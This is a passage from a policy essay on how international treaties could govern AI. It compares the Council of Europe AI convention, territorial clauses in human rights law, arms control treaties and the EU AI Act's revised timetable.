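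This reply works better for European states than for the others. The United States, Canada and Japan are outside that court's jurisdiction, so people there would depend on domestic judges and on UN treaties whose monitoring bodies have less power. If other treaties already protect people in the exempted fields, the exemptions do limited damage, but the convention also adds almost nothing in those fields.

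The drafters have a better answer on private companies. They describe the duty to address risks from companies as binding, even though the measures can differ, and require each party to announce its approach. A government that chose to do very little would have to put that choice on record. The convention's regular meeting of governments, the Conference of the Parties, can examine the effects of these declarations. Within two years of joining, each party must also report to the conference on how it is applying the convention to public bodies and companies. The Council of Europe expects the conference's findings and recommendations to help secure compliance.

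Those reports could expose a declaration that led to no action, as long as other governments were willing to complain. They would be less useful for checking the exemptions, because the reporting duty covers only what a party does under Article 3(1). A government need not explain how much surveillance it has classified as national security. The conference cannot impose penalties, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Commentators in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* complained about the lack of enforcement when the treaty opened for signature.

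Babická and Giacomin criticise the treaty's gaps but call its adoption a crucial step. They ask governments to close the gaps themselves by following Norway's example and by applying the convention to research and defence as far as possible. The request is reasonable for a government that already wants strict rules, but a government that negotiated for the gaps is unlikely to agree to it.

### Many signatures and one ratification

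The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. In September 2026, two years after it opened for signature, only the EU had ratified it and it was still not in force, as Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reported. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, the latest change in Overheid.nl's log.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five needed but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. None of its 27 countries has signed separately. Unless one does, the three must come from the 19 members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed. Ratifications by Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Japan, together with the EU's, would be enough to bring the treaty into force. If the last of these came on 10 January, the treaty would bind all five parties from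 1 May, the first day of the month after a three-month wait.

Portfolio's article draws on an essay by Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer who calls the convention "expressive hard law". He means that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now mostly expresses support for an idea. A government that signs gets credit for backing the first binding AI treaty while taking on very few obligations.

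Delay also has ordinary causes, since governments often need approval at home before they can ratify. The EU took twenty months from signature to ratification even though it already had its AI Act. Reluctant governments may also take the Conference of the Parties more seriously than some of the treaty's critics do. The conference has no power to punish, but over the years it could build up shared expectations about what good AI regulation requires, and a government might not want to be held to those while its competitors are not.

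It is hard to tell how much flexibility contributed to either the signatures or the delay. All four states that reportedly wanted to leave companies out later signed, which suggests that the compromise helped. But six of the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. Being able to choose what to do about companies has evidently not been enough to persuade them so far.

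The delay is not linked to the strictness of the option chosen either. Norway picked the stricter option on the first day and Ukraine picked the looser one, and neither has ratified. Two countries are weak evidence, but if the burden of regulating companies were the main obstacle, governments that want the looser option would be expected to ratify quickly, and none has. The only party to ratify is the EU, which had already passed the law that it is using to comply. Ratifying therefore required little change from the EU, so it is weak evidence of whether choice can persuade a government to do something new.

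American ratification looks especially unlikely. The United States signed under Joe Biden, but Donald Trump has stated his opposition to "globalist" regulation, and a looser text would not overcome that. If a later president did ratify, the United States could choose other appropriate measures and point to voluntary promises by its AI companies. The convention would then formally bind the country with most of the leading developers without necessarily requiring those developers to change anything.

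The drafters could have borrowed more from the Social Charter by requiring every party to apply a few duties to companies, such as telling people when they are talking to a machine and giving them a way to complain, and leaving the rest optional. They could also have allowed parties to change their declarations only to widen coverage. With either rule, the four states that wanted companies left out might not have signed. None of them has ratified, so losing their signatures would have made little difference so far. Adding such a rule now would be harder, because once the convention is in force, every party must accept an amendment, including any that joined because it could choose what to cover.

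## Limiting a treaty to a region

Governments that join the Council of Europe's AI convention can also choose where it applies. A country could join for its mainland alone and leave out a self-governing island territory. This would do little harm to some of the convention's duties, because someone refused a loan by a mainland bank will probably still live on the mainland next year, where the convention can protect them. It could do more harm to duties that cover training, because a company could train a model on the islands and run a copy on the mainland the same day.

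How well a regional limit works depends on whether the thing it regulates stays where the treaty requires it to be. Governments have limited treaties on human rights, nuclear weapons, missiles and tanks to particular regions, with very different results.

### A clause written for colonies

Article 56 (formerly Article 63) of the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights covers territories "for whose international relations" a state is responsible, which in 1950 mostly meant colonies. The convention does not apply in such a territory until the state sends a declaration to the Council of Europe. The state can do this when it ratifies or at any later time, and can name all its territories or only some. According to the text held by Poland's Sejm Library, the extension takes effect on the thirtieth day after the declaration arrives. The convention then applies "with due regard, however, to local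 requirements".

Britain insisted on the convention's colonial clause, as Anne-Isabelle Richard recounts in *The European Convention of Human Rights’ Colonial Clause* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Under earlier drafts, the convention would have applied automatically to overseas territories, except for political rights. In June 1950 British officials proposed that it apply only at home unless a state chose to extend it, and warned that Britain would otherwise take a very long time to ratify. Léopold Senghor, later president of Senegal and then one of four delegates from French Africa in the Council of Europe's assembly, proposed deleting the clause. The assembly agreed by 46 votes to 37, but the governments' ministers ignored the vote.

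The later extensions are mixed evidence for starting narrow. Britain's declaration of October 1953 listed 43 territories, according to an appendix to the dissent in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Loizidou v. Turquie*. The Netherlands extended the convention to Suriname and the Antilles in 1954, but people in Suriname could not send complaints to Strasbourg until 1964, and people in the Antilles could not until 1974. Belgium never extended it to the Congo. As Verfassungsblog points out, Britain had fought hardest for the clause but extended the convention furthest. It was also one of the first states to face a case over its conduct overseas, when Greece complained about British rule in Cyprus. Other colonial powers could see that extending the convention might expose them to similar complaints.

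### Three cases about the boundary

Britain's declaration covered the Isle of Man, which governs itself and is not part of the United Kingdom. In 1972 a court there sentenced Anthony Tyrer, aged 15, to three strokes of the birch for assaulting another pupil. Courts in England had lost the power to order such punishments in 1948. The island's attorney general argued that local requirements justified keeping the punishment, and mentioned a petition in favour with 31,000 signatures, on an island with about 45,000 voters.

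In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tyrer v. The United Kingdom* (1978), six of the seven judges found birching on the Isle of Man degrading, and all seven agreed that no local requirement changed the result. They said a local requirement needed "positive and conclusive proof", and that public opinion was not enough. Even proof would not have changed the result, because the convention bans degrading punishment absolutely. The island's senior judge then told its courts that birching breached the convention, but the law allowing it had still not been repealed in July 1981, according to Hansard (1981), the record of the British parliament.

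Once Britain had extended the convention to the island, the island could not easily get a weaker version of it. If an AI treaty contained a similar phrase, a territory with many data centres could use it to argue that testing was too expensive. The Strasbourg judges could reject the island's argument because they had jurisdiction over the case and an absolute rule to apply. Without a court, the other parties to an AI treaty would have to argue about every such claim themselves.

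In the second case, Turkey had set a territorial limit that the convention did not provide for. Turkish troops had stopped Mrs Loizidou, a Cypriot, from reaching property she claimed in northern Cyprus. Turkey was a party to the convention, but at that time states could choose whether to let individuals complain and whether to accept the court's jurisdiction. Turkey accepted individual complaints in 1987 and the court's jurisdiction in 1990, both only for acts within its national territory.

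In March 1995 the European Court of Human Rights held, by sixteen votes to two, that these territorial limits were invalid. The clauses on accepting complaints and jurisdiction let states set time limits but had no provision for territorial ones. The judges reasoned that enforcement would differ from one country to the next if every state could add its own limits. They also held that a state can have duties in an area outside its borders that its army effectively controls.

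Turkey replied that if its limits were invalid, so was its acceptance. The judges struck out the limits but kept the acceptance. They said Turkey had taken a known risk, because several governments had questioned its first declaration before it filed the second. In December 1996 the court held Turkey responsible for a continuing violation of Mrs Loizidou's property rights, according to the European Database of Asylum Law's *ECtHR* summary.

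The two dissenting judges thought that a court could reject a state's declaration as a whole but could not split it, because the state had agreed only to the whole. They had a point, since Turkey ended up with an obligation it had expressly refused. A government that expected the same treatment under an AI treaty might stay out. But the majority relied on the special character of a human rights convention, which protects individuals and is more than an exchange of promises between states. A cap on training would be mostly an exchange of promises, so a court would have less reason to hold a state to more than it had promised.

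In the third case, by contrast, the claim failed. Quark Fishing's boat had a licence to catch Patagonian toothfish off South Georgia, a British territory in the South Atlantic, every year from 1997 until the authorities refused one for 2001. The foreign secretary in London had given instructions that excluded the boat, which English courts found unlawful. The company sought damages under the convention's first protocol, which protects property. Britain had extended the convention to South Georgia but not this protocol.

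In *Quark Fishing Ltd. v. The United Kingdom* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously refused to hear the complaint. The judges said that the rule about effective control does not replace the system of declarations. They accepted that the world had changed a good deal since the colonial period, but said that interpretation "cannot unwrite provisions contained in the Convention". Only an amendment could end the system, and Britain did not have to explain why it had not extended the protocol to the territory.

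Mrs Loizidou could therefore bring a claim about land that Turkey had occupied since 1974, while Quark could not bring one about waters that Britain had administered for most of a century. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Law beyond borders*, a later decision on a complaint by people removed from the Chagos Islands suggests that permanent control of a territory, without a declaration, is unlikely to make the convention apply there, because effective control does so only in exceptional circumstances.

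The difference comes from the text, which provided for the limit Britain used but not the one Turkey invented. Article 56 may still leave a state responsible when its own officials act directly in a dependent territory, according to *The «Colonial Clause» and Extraterritorial Application of Human Rights*. That did not help Quark, although a minister in London had given the order and British officials posted to the region ran the territory's government. If an AI treaty copied Article 56, a minister in Norland's capital could probably order a banned training run in the Outer Isles without breaching the treaty. Drafters could prevent this by adding one sentence that makes each party responsible for what its officials do anywhere.

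### The clause in the AI convention

Article 32 of the Council of Europe's AI convention derives from these clauses. A state may name the territories covered when it signs or ratifies, and add others later by declaration. The addition takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The certified text contains no reference to local requirements, so the convention applies to an added territory as it does to the mainland. A state can also remove a named territory with the same notice.

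The Council of Europe's explanatory report adds that excluding part of a state's territory without a valid reason would be incompatible with the treaty's purpose, a restriction that the article itself does not contain. A valid reason might be that the place has a different legal status or its own legal system. The Outer Isles would qualify, unlike a mainland province that merely wanted more data centres. Norland's government could try to get round this restriction by creating a special economic zone with its own technology law and citing that law as its reason. The convention has no court that could strike out the exclusion in the way the Strasbourg judges struck out Turkey's.

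A gap like that is mostly tolerable in this convention, because the mainland's rules can still apply to a mainland bank that uses software running in the Outer Isles. A gap in a weapons treaty can be much more dangerous.

### A nuclear-free zone that grew state by state

The Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. It opened for signature in 1967, and 21 states signed that year, including Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *1995 Review and Extension Conference*.

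The treaty could enter into force only after every state in the region had ratified it. Outside states with territories there also had to ratify a first protocol, and the nuclear powers had to ratify a second, in which they promised not to use nuclear weapons against the members. The members also had to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If these had been the only terms, one reluctant government could have kept the treaty out of force for decades.

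Article 28 let a state waive these conditions, and the treaty would then bind it without waiting for the other states. The NUS Centre for International Law, in Singapore, dates the treaty's entry into force to 22 April 1968. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* gives 25 April 1969, when eleven states had ratified and waived the conditions. Both dates are defensible, because the treaty began to operate in 1968 between the first states to waive, but they could not set up its agency until there were eleven of them.

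Under Article 4 of the IAEA's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America (Tlatelolco Treaty)*, the zone covers the territories of the states for which the treaty is in force, so it grew as more states joined. It expands to a much larger part of the western hemisphere, including areas of ocean, only when all the original conditions are met.

Brazil ratified in January 1968 without a waiver, so the treaty did not bind it until 30 May 1994, according to the Dutch treaty database, Verdragenbank. Chile ratified in 1974, and the treaty took effect there on 18 January 1994, the day Argentina ratified. Cuba was the last country to join, in October 2002.

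The waiver let the willing states start early, but it did not persuade Argentina and Brazil to join. Their return to civilian government and their 1991 agreement to inspect each other's nuclear plants probably did more. The members also amended the treaty in the early 1990s, partly to make the IAEA responsible for special inspections. After that, the treaty's design made it easy for the two countries to join, because they did not need to negotiate a new one.

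The outside powers also took a long time to ratify. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Britain ratified both protocols in 1969, the Soviet Union ratified the second in 1979, and France ratified the first in August 1992, 25 years after the treaty opened for signature.

Tlatelolco had some advantages. Nobody in the region had a nuclear weapon to give up, and anyone who wanted one would have needed reactors or enrichment plants, which stay in one place and which inspectors can visit. A region without leading AI developers could similarly ban very large training runs before anyone attempts one there. Its members would give up little today, and the ban would stop companies from moving there to escape limits elsewhere. The United States and China could sign a protocol promising not to let their companies break the ban. But people in the region would still be exposed to models those companies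 trained at home.

### Missiles that could come back

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile launched from a large truck, with three nuclear warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. NATO responded by putting American missiles in Western Europe from 1983. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on a regional limit. Neither side would have kept any of these missiles in Europe, but each could have kept 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones in the United States.

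This plan had a weakness, because the Soviet Union could bring the missiles back in a crisis. It might not even need to, since an SS-20 just east of the Urals could still hit much of Western Europe. Japan was also unhappy about a deal that would remove the missiles from Europe but leave them within range of Japan.

Inspection would have been harder too. If each side could keep 100 warheads, it could also keep the factories, spare parts, trained crews and test flights that went with them. An inspector who found a missile would have to work out whether it was permitted, whereas under a complete ban a single missile would prove a violation.

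Gorbachev accepted worldwide elimination in July 1987, and the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, wherever they were. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them.

In the INF Treaty, then, negotiators dropped a regional limit before it could fail, but they kept a limit on membership. China was never a party and built many missiles in the banned range. The United States left in August 2019, mainly because it accused Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile, though American officials had also complained that the treaty did not bind China.

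### Tanks west of the Urals

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) kept a regional limit, and for some years it worked. Twenty-two states signed the treaty in November 1990. It capped tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each have up to 20,000 tanks in this area. Smaller zones inside it had their own limits, so that neither alliance could mass its forces where the two met in central Europe.

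Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, where they would not count towards its limits. It also reassigned some army units to the navy and claimed that the limits no longer applied to them. Other governments objected, and in June 1991 the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the pieces of equipment it had moved.

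Yet the tanks beyond the Urals did not ruin the treaty, because NATO mainly feared a surprise attack. Bringing thousands of tanks back by rail would take weeks, and satellites would probably spot the trains. A tank in Siberia also cannot fire at Germany, whereas an SS-20 missile could threaten Europe from Asia and return much faster. So a regional limit can work for movable things if they can do little harm from outside the region and other governments would notice their return in time to react.

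The worst arguments were about the flanks, the northern and southern edges of the treaty area. These had a separate limit so that the Soviet Union could not shift forces from central Europe to the borders of Norway or Turkey. After the Soviet Union broke up, this limit restricted what Russia could keep in parts of its own country, around St Petersburg and in the North Caucasus. Russia went to war in Chechnya in December 1994 and wanted more armour in the south than the treaty allowed. It missed the November 1995 deadline for meeting the flank limit.

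In May 1996 the parties removed several Russian regions from the flank zone and gave Russia until May 1999 to meet the remaining limits. This kept Russia in the treaty, but it also showed Moscow that it could miss a deadline and get better terms. Russia's neighbours on the flanks had the most to lose from this precedent.

The parties signed a broader revision in 1999, which replaced the limits for each alliance with limits for each country. NATO's members refused to ratify it until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova. In 2004 NATO admitted Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had never joined the CFE treaty, so the treaty did not limit forces stationed there. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended their own participation. The parties disagreed about much more than zones, but the drafters had designed the zones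 for two alliances. One of those alliances dissolved within a year of signing, and the parties never brought a full replacement into force.

### What stays put in AI

An AI treaty might regulate some things that are about as hard to move as a nuclear reactor and others that are easier to move than any missile. The times here are rough estimates.

| What the treaty regulates | Time to get it across a border | What an inspector could see |
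|---|---|---|
| Large data centre | It stays put; a new one takes months at the very least | Buildings, power supply, cooling |
| AI chips | Days or weeks | Cargo, if someone checks it |
| Researchers | Weeks or months | Visas and job changes |
| Model weights | Minutes or hours | Very little |
| Remote access | None, because nothing has to move | Customer records, if the provider shares them |

A regional limit works best for data centres. The fastest construction Finke found took about four months, so members would usually see a replacement being built outside the region before anyone could use it. But this warning would help them little if the new site were in Estmark and Estmark had not joined.

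Chips are easier to move than the buildings that hold them. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 of Nvidia's eight-chip servers, which weigh roughly 130 kilograms each, or about 160 tonnes in total. Two large cargo planes could carry them. Once installed, the servers would draw more than 12 megawatts, not counting cooling, so the shipment is much easier to hide than the data centre that receives it. Negotiators should also expect a repeat of what happened at the Urals, because a treaty that counts chips only from the day it takes effect gives owners a strong reason to ship them out of the region beforehand. If governments exchange lists of their data centres before accepting any limit, they could make this harder by also listing chips held abroad.

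A purely regional limit is close to hopeless for model weights, because they are so easy to copy and send. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits a second can send in about 13 minutes. A developer that sends weights from Norland to Estmark also still has them in Norland, whereas the Soviet Union had one tank fewer in Europe when it moved a tank to Siberia. Members could protect unreleased weights by requiring good security wherever a developer keeps them, but once anyone can download a model, a border makes almost no difference to who has it.

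With remote access, even copying is unnecessary. A company in Norland can rent chips in Estmark and train its model there without owning a server. The European Court of Human Rights' idea of effective control is useful here, although the court developed it for cases involving armies. A treaty could apply it by making Norland responsible for large training runs that its companies control, wherever the chips are. It could also require data-centre owners in member states to check who their foreign customers are. The company might avoid the first rule by moving its headquarters out of Norland, but that is slower and more public than renting chips, and Norland could make it expensive.

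Researchers probably can't move abroad as easily as their legal right to travel suggests. An engineer who moves to Estmark needs a job, a very large number of chips and often a school for the children. If the members keep chips out of Estmark, many of the people who train large models will have little reason to go. But a researcher whose main contribution is a better algorithm needs much less equipment, and can send the idea home by email. Democratic governments would also find it hard to justify stopping people from emigrating. A regional limit on research would therefore be much weaker than one on data centres, even if both appeared in the same treaty.

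Rules about selling and using AI depend less on any of this, because the customers stay in the region. The EU can apply its AI Act to a model trained in Texas if the company sells it in Europe. But a rule for European customers gives Europeans little protection from a model that might escape control or help someone attack a power grid. For that, they would need limits where the model is trained, which today mostly requires the consent of the United States and China. Tlatelolco's members waited 25 years for the last of the outside powers they needed, but none of their neighbours built a nuclear weapon in that time.

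## Postponing obligations to a later date

A government that refuses a duty today will often accept one that starts in five years. The minister who signs may have left office by then, and officials have time to write laws and hire inspectors. But if the ten parties to the Testing Treaty postpone testing until the treaty's second anniversary, the laboratories may still not be ready, or a new government in Norland may want two more years.

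Whether a postponed obligation takes effect depends a good deal on how the drafters worded the delay. Some set a date or a series of steps, while others only promised progress. Because AI develops so quickly, even an obligation that takes effect on schedule can come too late.

### Rights that arrive gradually

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, adopted in 1966, includes rights to health care, housing, schooling and fair wages. Poor countries could not provide all of this at once, so Article 2(1) requires each party to "take steps", to the maximum of its available resources, towards achieving the rights "progressively". Lawyers call this progressive realisation. It has no deadline, so a government that has done very little for ten years can still plead a lack of money.

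The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the covenant, tried to limit this excuse in *General comment No. 3* (1990). It wrote that the covenant also imposes obligations "of immediate effect", and highlighted two. A government must guarantee from the start that people can exercise the rights without discrimination, and it must begin to take deliberate, concrete steps within a reasonably short time of joining. The committee also expects every party to provide a minimum of each right, such as essential food, basic shelter and primary health care. A government that falls short has to show that it made every effort with the resources it had, and one that deliberately weakens its protection of a right has to justify doing so.

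The committee's comments do not bind governments, which can argue for years about what they can afford. Article 14 of the covenant handles delay better because it makes a government set its own deadline, which others can then hold it to. A party without free, compulsory primary schooling has two years to adopt a detailed plan for introducing it, and the plan must state how many years that will take.

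An AI treaty could split its duties in a similar way. Norland might need years to build a laboratory that can test models for help with biological weapons, but it could start reporting large training runs the week it joined. Lack of money would also be a poor excuse for delay by the countries with the leading developers.

### Disarmament without a date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines precisely which countries may keep nuclear weapons but is vague about when they must give them up. The treaty, which took effect in 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, and every other state that joins must forgo nuclear weapons.

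That date had passed before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no government could rush a test to get into the privileged group. The date also closed the group permanently. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons, which it has refused to do.

In return, Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no date for disarmament, so a nuclear power can claim to comply as long as it is willing to negotiate. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty includes concluding the negotiations, but the court could not add a deadline to the treaty.

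According to estimates by the Federation of American Scientists, the world had just under 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1970, about 70,000 in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. The reductions came after the Cold War eased and Washington and Moscow made separate agreements. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably played a small part. A country that is asked to stay out of frontier AI while the United States and China keep their strongest models would be wise to ask for a date when those two countries' own obligations will begin.

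### Treaties that run out

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its parties had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. On 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, without a vote. As part of the same package, they agreed to strengthen the reviews held every five years and adopted a list of goals, including finishing the text of a nuclear test ban by 1996.

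States without nuclear weapons gave up their best bargaining tool that day, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty end. Governments finished the text of the test-ban treaty on time, but the treaty still isn't in force. A series of fixed extensions might have kept more pressure on the nuclear powers. But each renewal would also have put the ban on new nuclear-armed states at risk, and most governments evidently preferred not to take that chance.

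An earlier arms control agreement lapsed. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. The first proposal was for a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American delegate, argued for the time limit. He reasoned that bombs dropped from balloons would kill at random because nobody could aim them. A later machine might be accurate enough to shorten wars, and he did not want to renounce it before anyone had seen it.

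The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, shortly before the ban expired. In 1907 a second conference renewed it until the end of a third, but France, Germany and Russia did not join the renewed ban, and the third conference never met. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya.

Crozier's argument was sensible, and people who want only a temporary cap on AI training make a similar one. But governments readily accepted the ban when the weapon barely worked, and the ban expired just as the weapon was starting to work. Finke's proposed five-year cap on training could also expire at the wrong time if AI improved quickly in the fifth year. The drafters of the NPT at least required the parties to meet and decide how long to extend the treaty.

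### Seven years without war crimes cases

The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, let new members postpone accepting part of the court's jurisdiction. Under Article 124, a state could declare on joining that for seven years it did not accept jurisdiction over war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory. The court could still try genocide and crimes against humanity. A state could withdraw the declaration early but could not renew it.

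France and Colombia were the first to use the article. France worried that people would accuse its soldiers on peacekeeping missions. Its seven years would have run until the middle of 2009, but it withdrew the declaration in 2008. Colombia joined in 2002, during a war with guerrilla and paramilitary groups, and its declaration expired on schedule at the end of October 2009. Both governments therefore ended up with the full duty. Neither could have got more time without leaving the court, which would have been a much more public step than asking for an extension.

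Ukraine became the third state to use the exemption in Article 124 of the Rome Statute when the statute took effect there in January 2025. It excluded only war crimes by its own nationals, so that the International Criminal Court could still try Russians for crimes in Ukraine. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 124 allows a state to limit the exemption to its own nationals. The parties had voted in 2015 to delete the article, but the deletion needs ratification by seven-eighths of them and had not taken effect by then.

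Even a delay that ends on time can leave a permanent gap. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor treated war crimes in Colombia as within the court's jurisdiction only from 1 November 2009. War crimes from the previous seven years remain permanently outside it, unless they also count as genocide or crimes against humanity. The Testing Treaty's two-year delay could leave a similar gap for models released before it ended.

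### Destroying chemical weapons in steps

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave its original members ten years to destroy their stocks. They had to destroy 1% of their most dangerous class of weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of it within ten. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watched the work and recorded the amounts destroyed.

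| Share destroyed | Original deadline |
|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 |
| 20% | April 2002 |
| 45% | April 2004 |
| 100% | April 2007 |

Russia and the United States had declared the largest stocks of chemical weapons, about 40,000 and 28,000 tonnes, and both finished destroying them years late. Russia destroyed the first 1% of its stock in April 2003, three years after the original deadline for that step. The convention allowed the parties to extend the final deadline by up to five years, and they gave both countries the full extension, to 29 April 2012. By then the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock and Russia about 60%. Russia finished on 27 September 2017 and the United States on 7 July 2023, more than sixteen years after the original final deadline.

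Much of the delay had ordinary causes. Russia was short of money and relied partly on foreign aid to build its destruction plants. In the United States, people who lived near the depots objected to incinerators, and Congress made the army look for other methods. The last two plants, in Colorado and Kentucky, opened years late.

The other parties could not legally grant a second extension. In late 2011 they decided instead that countries that missed the deadline should finish as soon as possible, set a target date and report regularly on their progress. Only Iran voted against the decision. It was an awkward way to handle a fixed deadline, but probably the right one, since punishing Russia and the United States would not have sped up construction of the plants.

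The timetable worked in the end partly because destroying a shell is irreversible and inspectors can count the shells that remain. The early deadlines were useful even when a country missed them. Russia's failure to destroy 1% of its stockpile by 2000 was an early sign that it might miss the final date. But inspectors could count only what a government had declared. In 2018, a few months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it.

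An AI treaty could use the same kind of steps for chips. It could require owners to move 20% of their chips into monitored sites by one date and 45% by a later one, so the parties would see early who was falling behind. Percentage targets would be useless for model weights, because a government that deletes 45% of its copies still has the model.

### The EU's timetable for AI

The EU's AI Act, a regional law rather than a treaty, has the most detailed timetable so far for AI rules. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act and changed several of the dates. The original dates here come from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, and the changes come from the omnibus itself.

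| Duty | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on some uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
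| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

In the act, "high-risk" describes systems that could badly affect someone's safety or rights, such as software that ranks job applicants, and has little to do with superintelligence. Developers of these systems will have to meet standards including ones for data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers already have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

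The early duties took effect on time, but the EU postponed the ones that needed the most preparation. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament voted for the change on 16 June. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due.

### Why the high-risk rules moved

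The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the original proposal for the change, gives mainly practical reasons. Several governments were late in choosing the authorities to enforce the act and the bodies to assess AI systems. Harmonised standards, the technical documents that tell companies in detail how to meet a legal requirement, were also missing. A company that follows one counts as complying. Without one, it has to work out for itself what "accurate" or "robust" means, and the regulator may disagree. The Commission feared that this would raise costs and slow innovation. It estimated that the whole package, which contained many other changes, could save €297 million to €433 million.

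The standards were late. The Commission requested them from two European standards organisations in May 2023, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its publisher has since updated. The organisations missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and a second that August. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

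Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The article also mentions media reports of lobbying by large American and European companies, and of concerns from Washington. Both accounts can be true, because the missing standards made it much easier for companies that disliked the rules to ask for a delay.

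Armangau (2025), in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, reports that some experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes nearly the opposite complaint. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" instead of fixing this.

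The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with a final date by which the rules would apply in any case. The governments and the Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. They were probably right, because industry experts do much of the work on technical standards, and a start date that depended on the standards would have given some of them a reason to go slowly. The drawback is that companies have until December 2027 even if every standard is ready a year earlier.

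If the standards are still missing in late 2027, lawmakers will again have to decide whether to postpone the obligations. Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on another extension. That is sound legal advice, but a company that had ignored the 2026 date would have saved money. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave developing countries extra time because they were poorer, whereas the EU gave it to everyone, including companies that had already paid to prepare.

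Moving the dates also opened the rest of the act to changes. The act had required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now requires them only to take measures to support this. Machinery is now exempt from most of the act's direct requirements and is covered instead by a separate law, which the Commission has to update by August 2028. But lawmakers also added the bans on sexual images and child abuse material. Governments that reopen a treaty to change one date should expect other parties to propose their own changes, some of which may loosen the treaty while others tighten it.

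The EU could do all this in about eight months because it can amend its laws without every country's consent. Postponing a fixed date in a treaty is harder, so the parties may have to keep the date even when the laboratories aren't ready. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention faced the same difficulty in 2012 and responded by tolerating a breach.

### Systems released before the deadline

Under the AI Act, a developer that released a general-purpose model before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. A model released on 1 August 2025 therefore got two extra years, while one released on 3 August had to comply at once. The 2026 amendment did not change this deadline. Many of the older models will probably have few users by then, but their developers will still have to document them.

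High-risk systems get a more generous rule. If a company puts one on the market before the high-risk duties start, the duties never apply to that system unless its design changes significantly. The main exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The European Parliament and Council also made clear that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards.

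A company that launches software for ranking job applicants in November 2027 could sell the same software to a new private employer in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply. Most companies update their software often, so many systems will eventually lose the exemption. But a company could hold back an improvement to keep it, and that incentive conflicts with the law's safety purpose.

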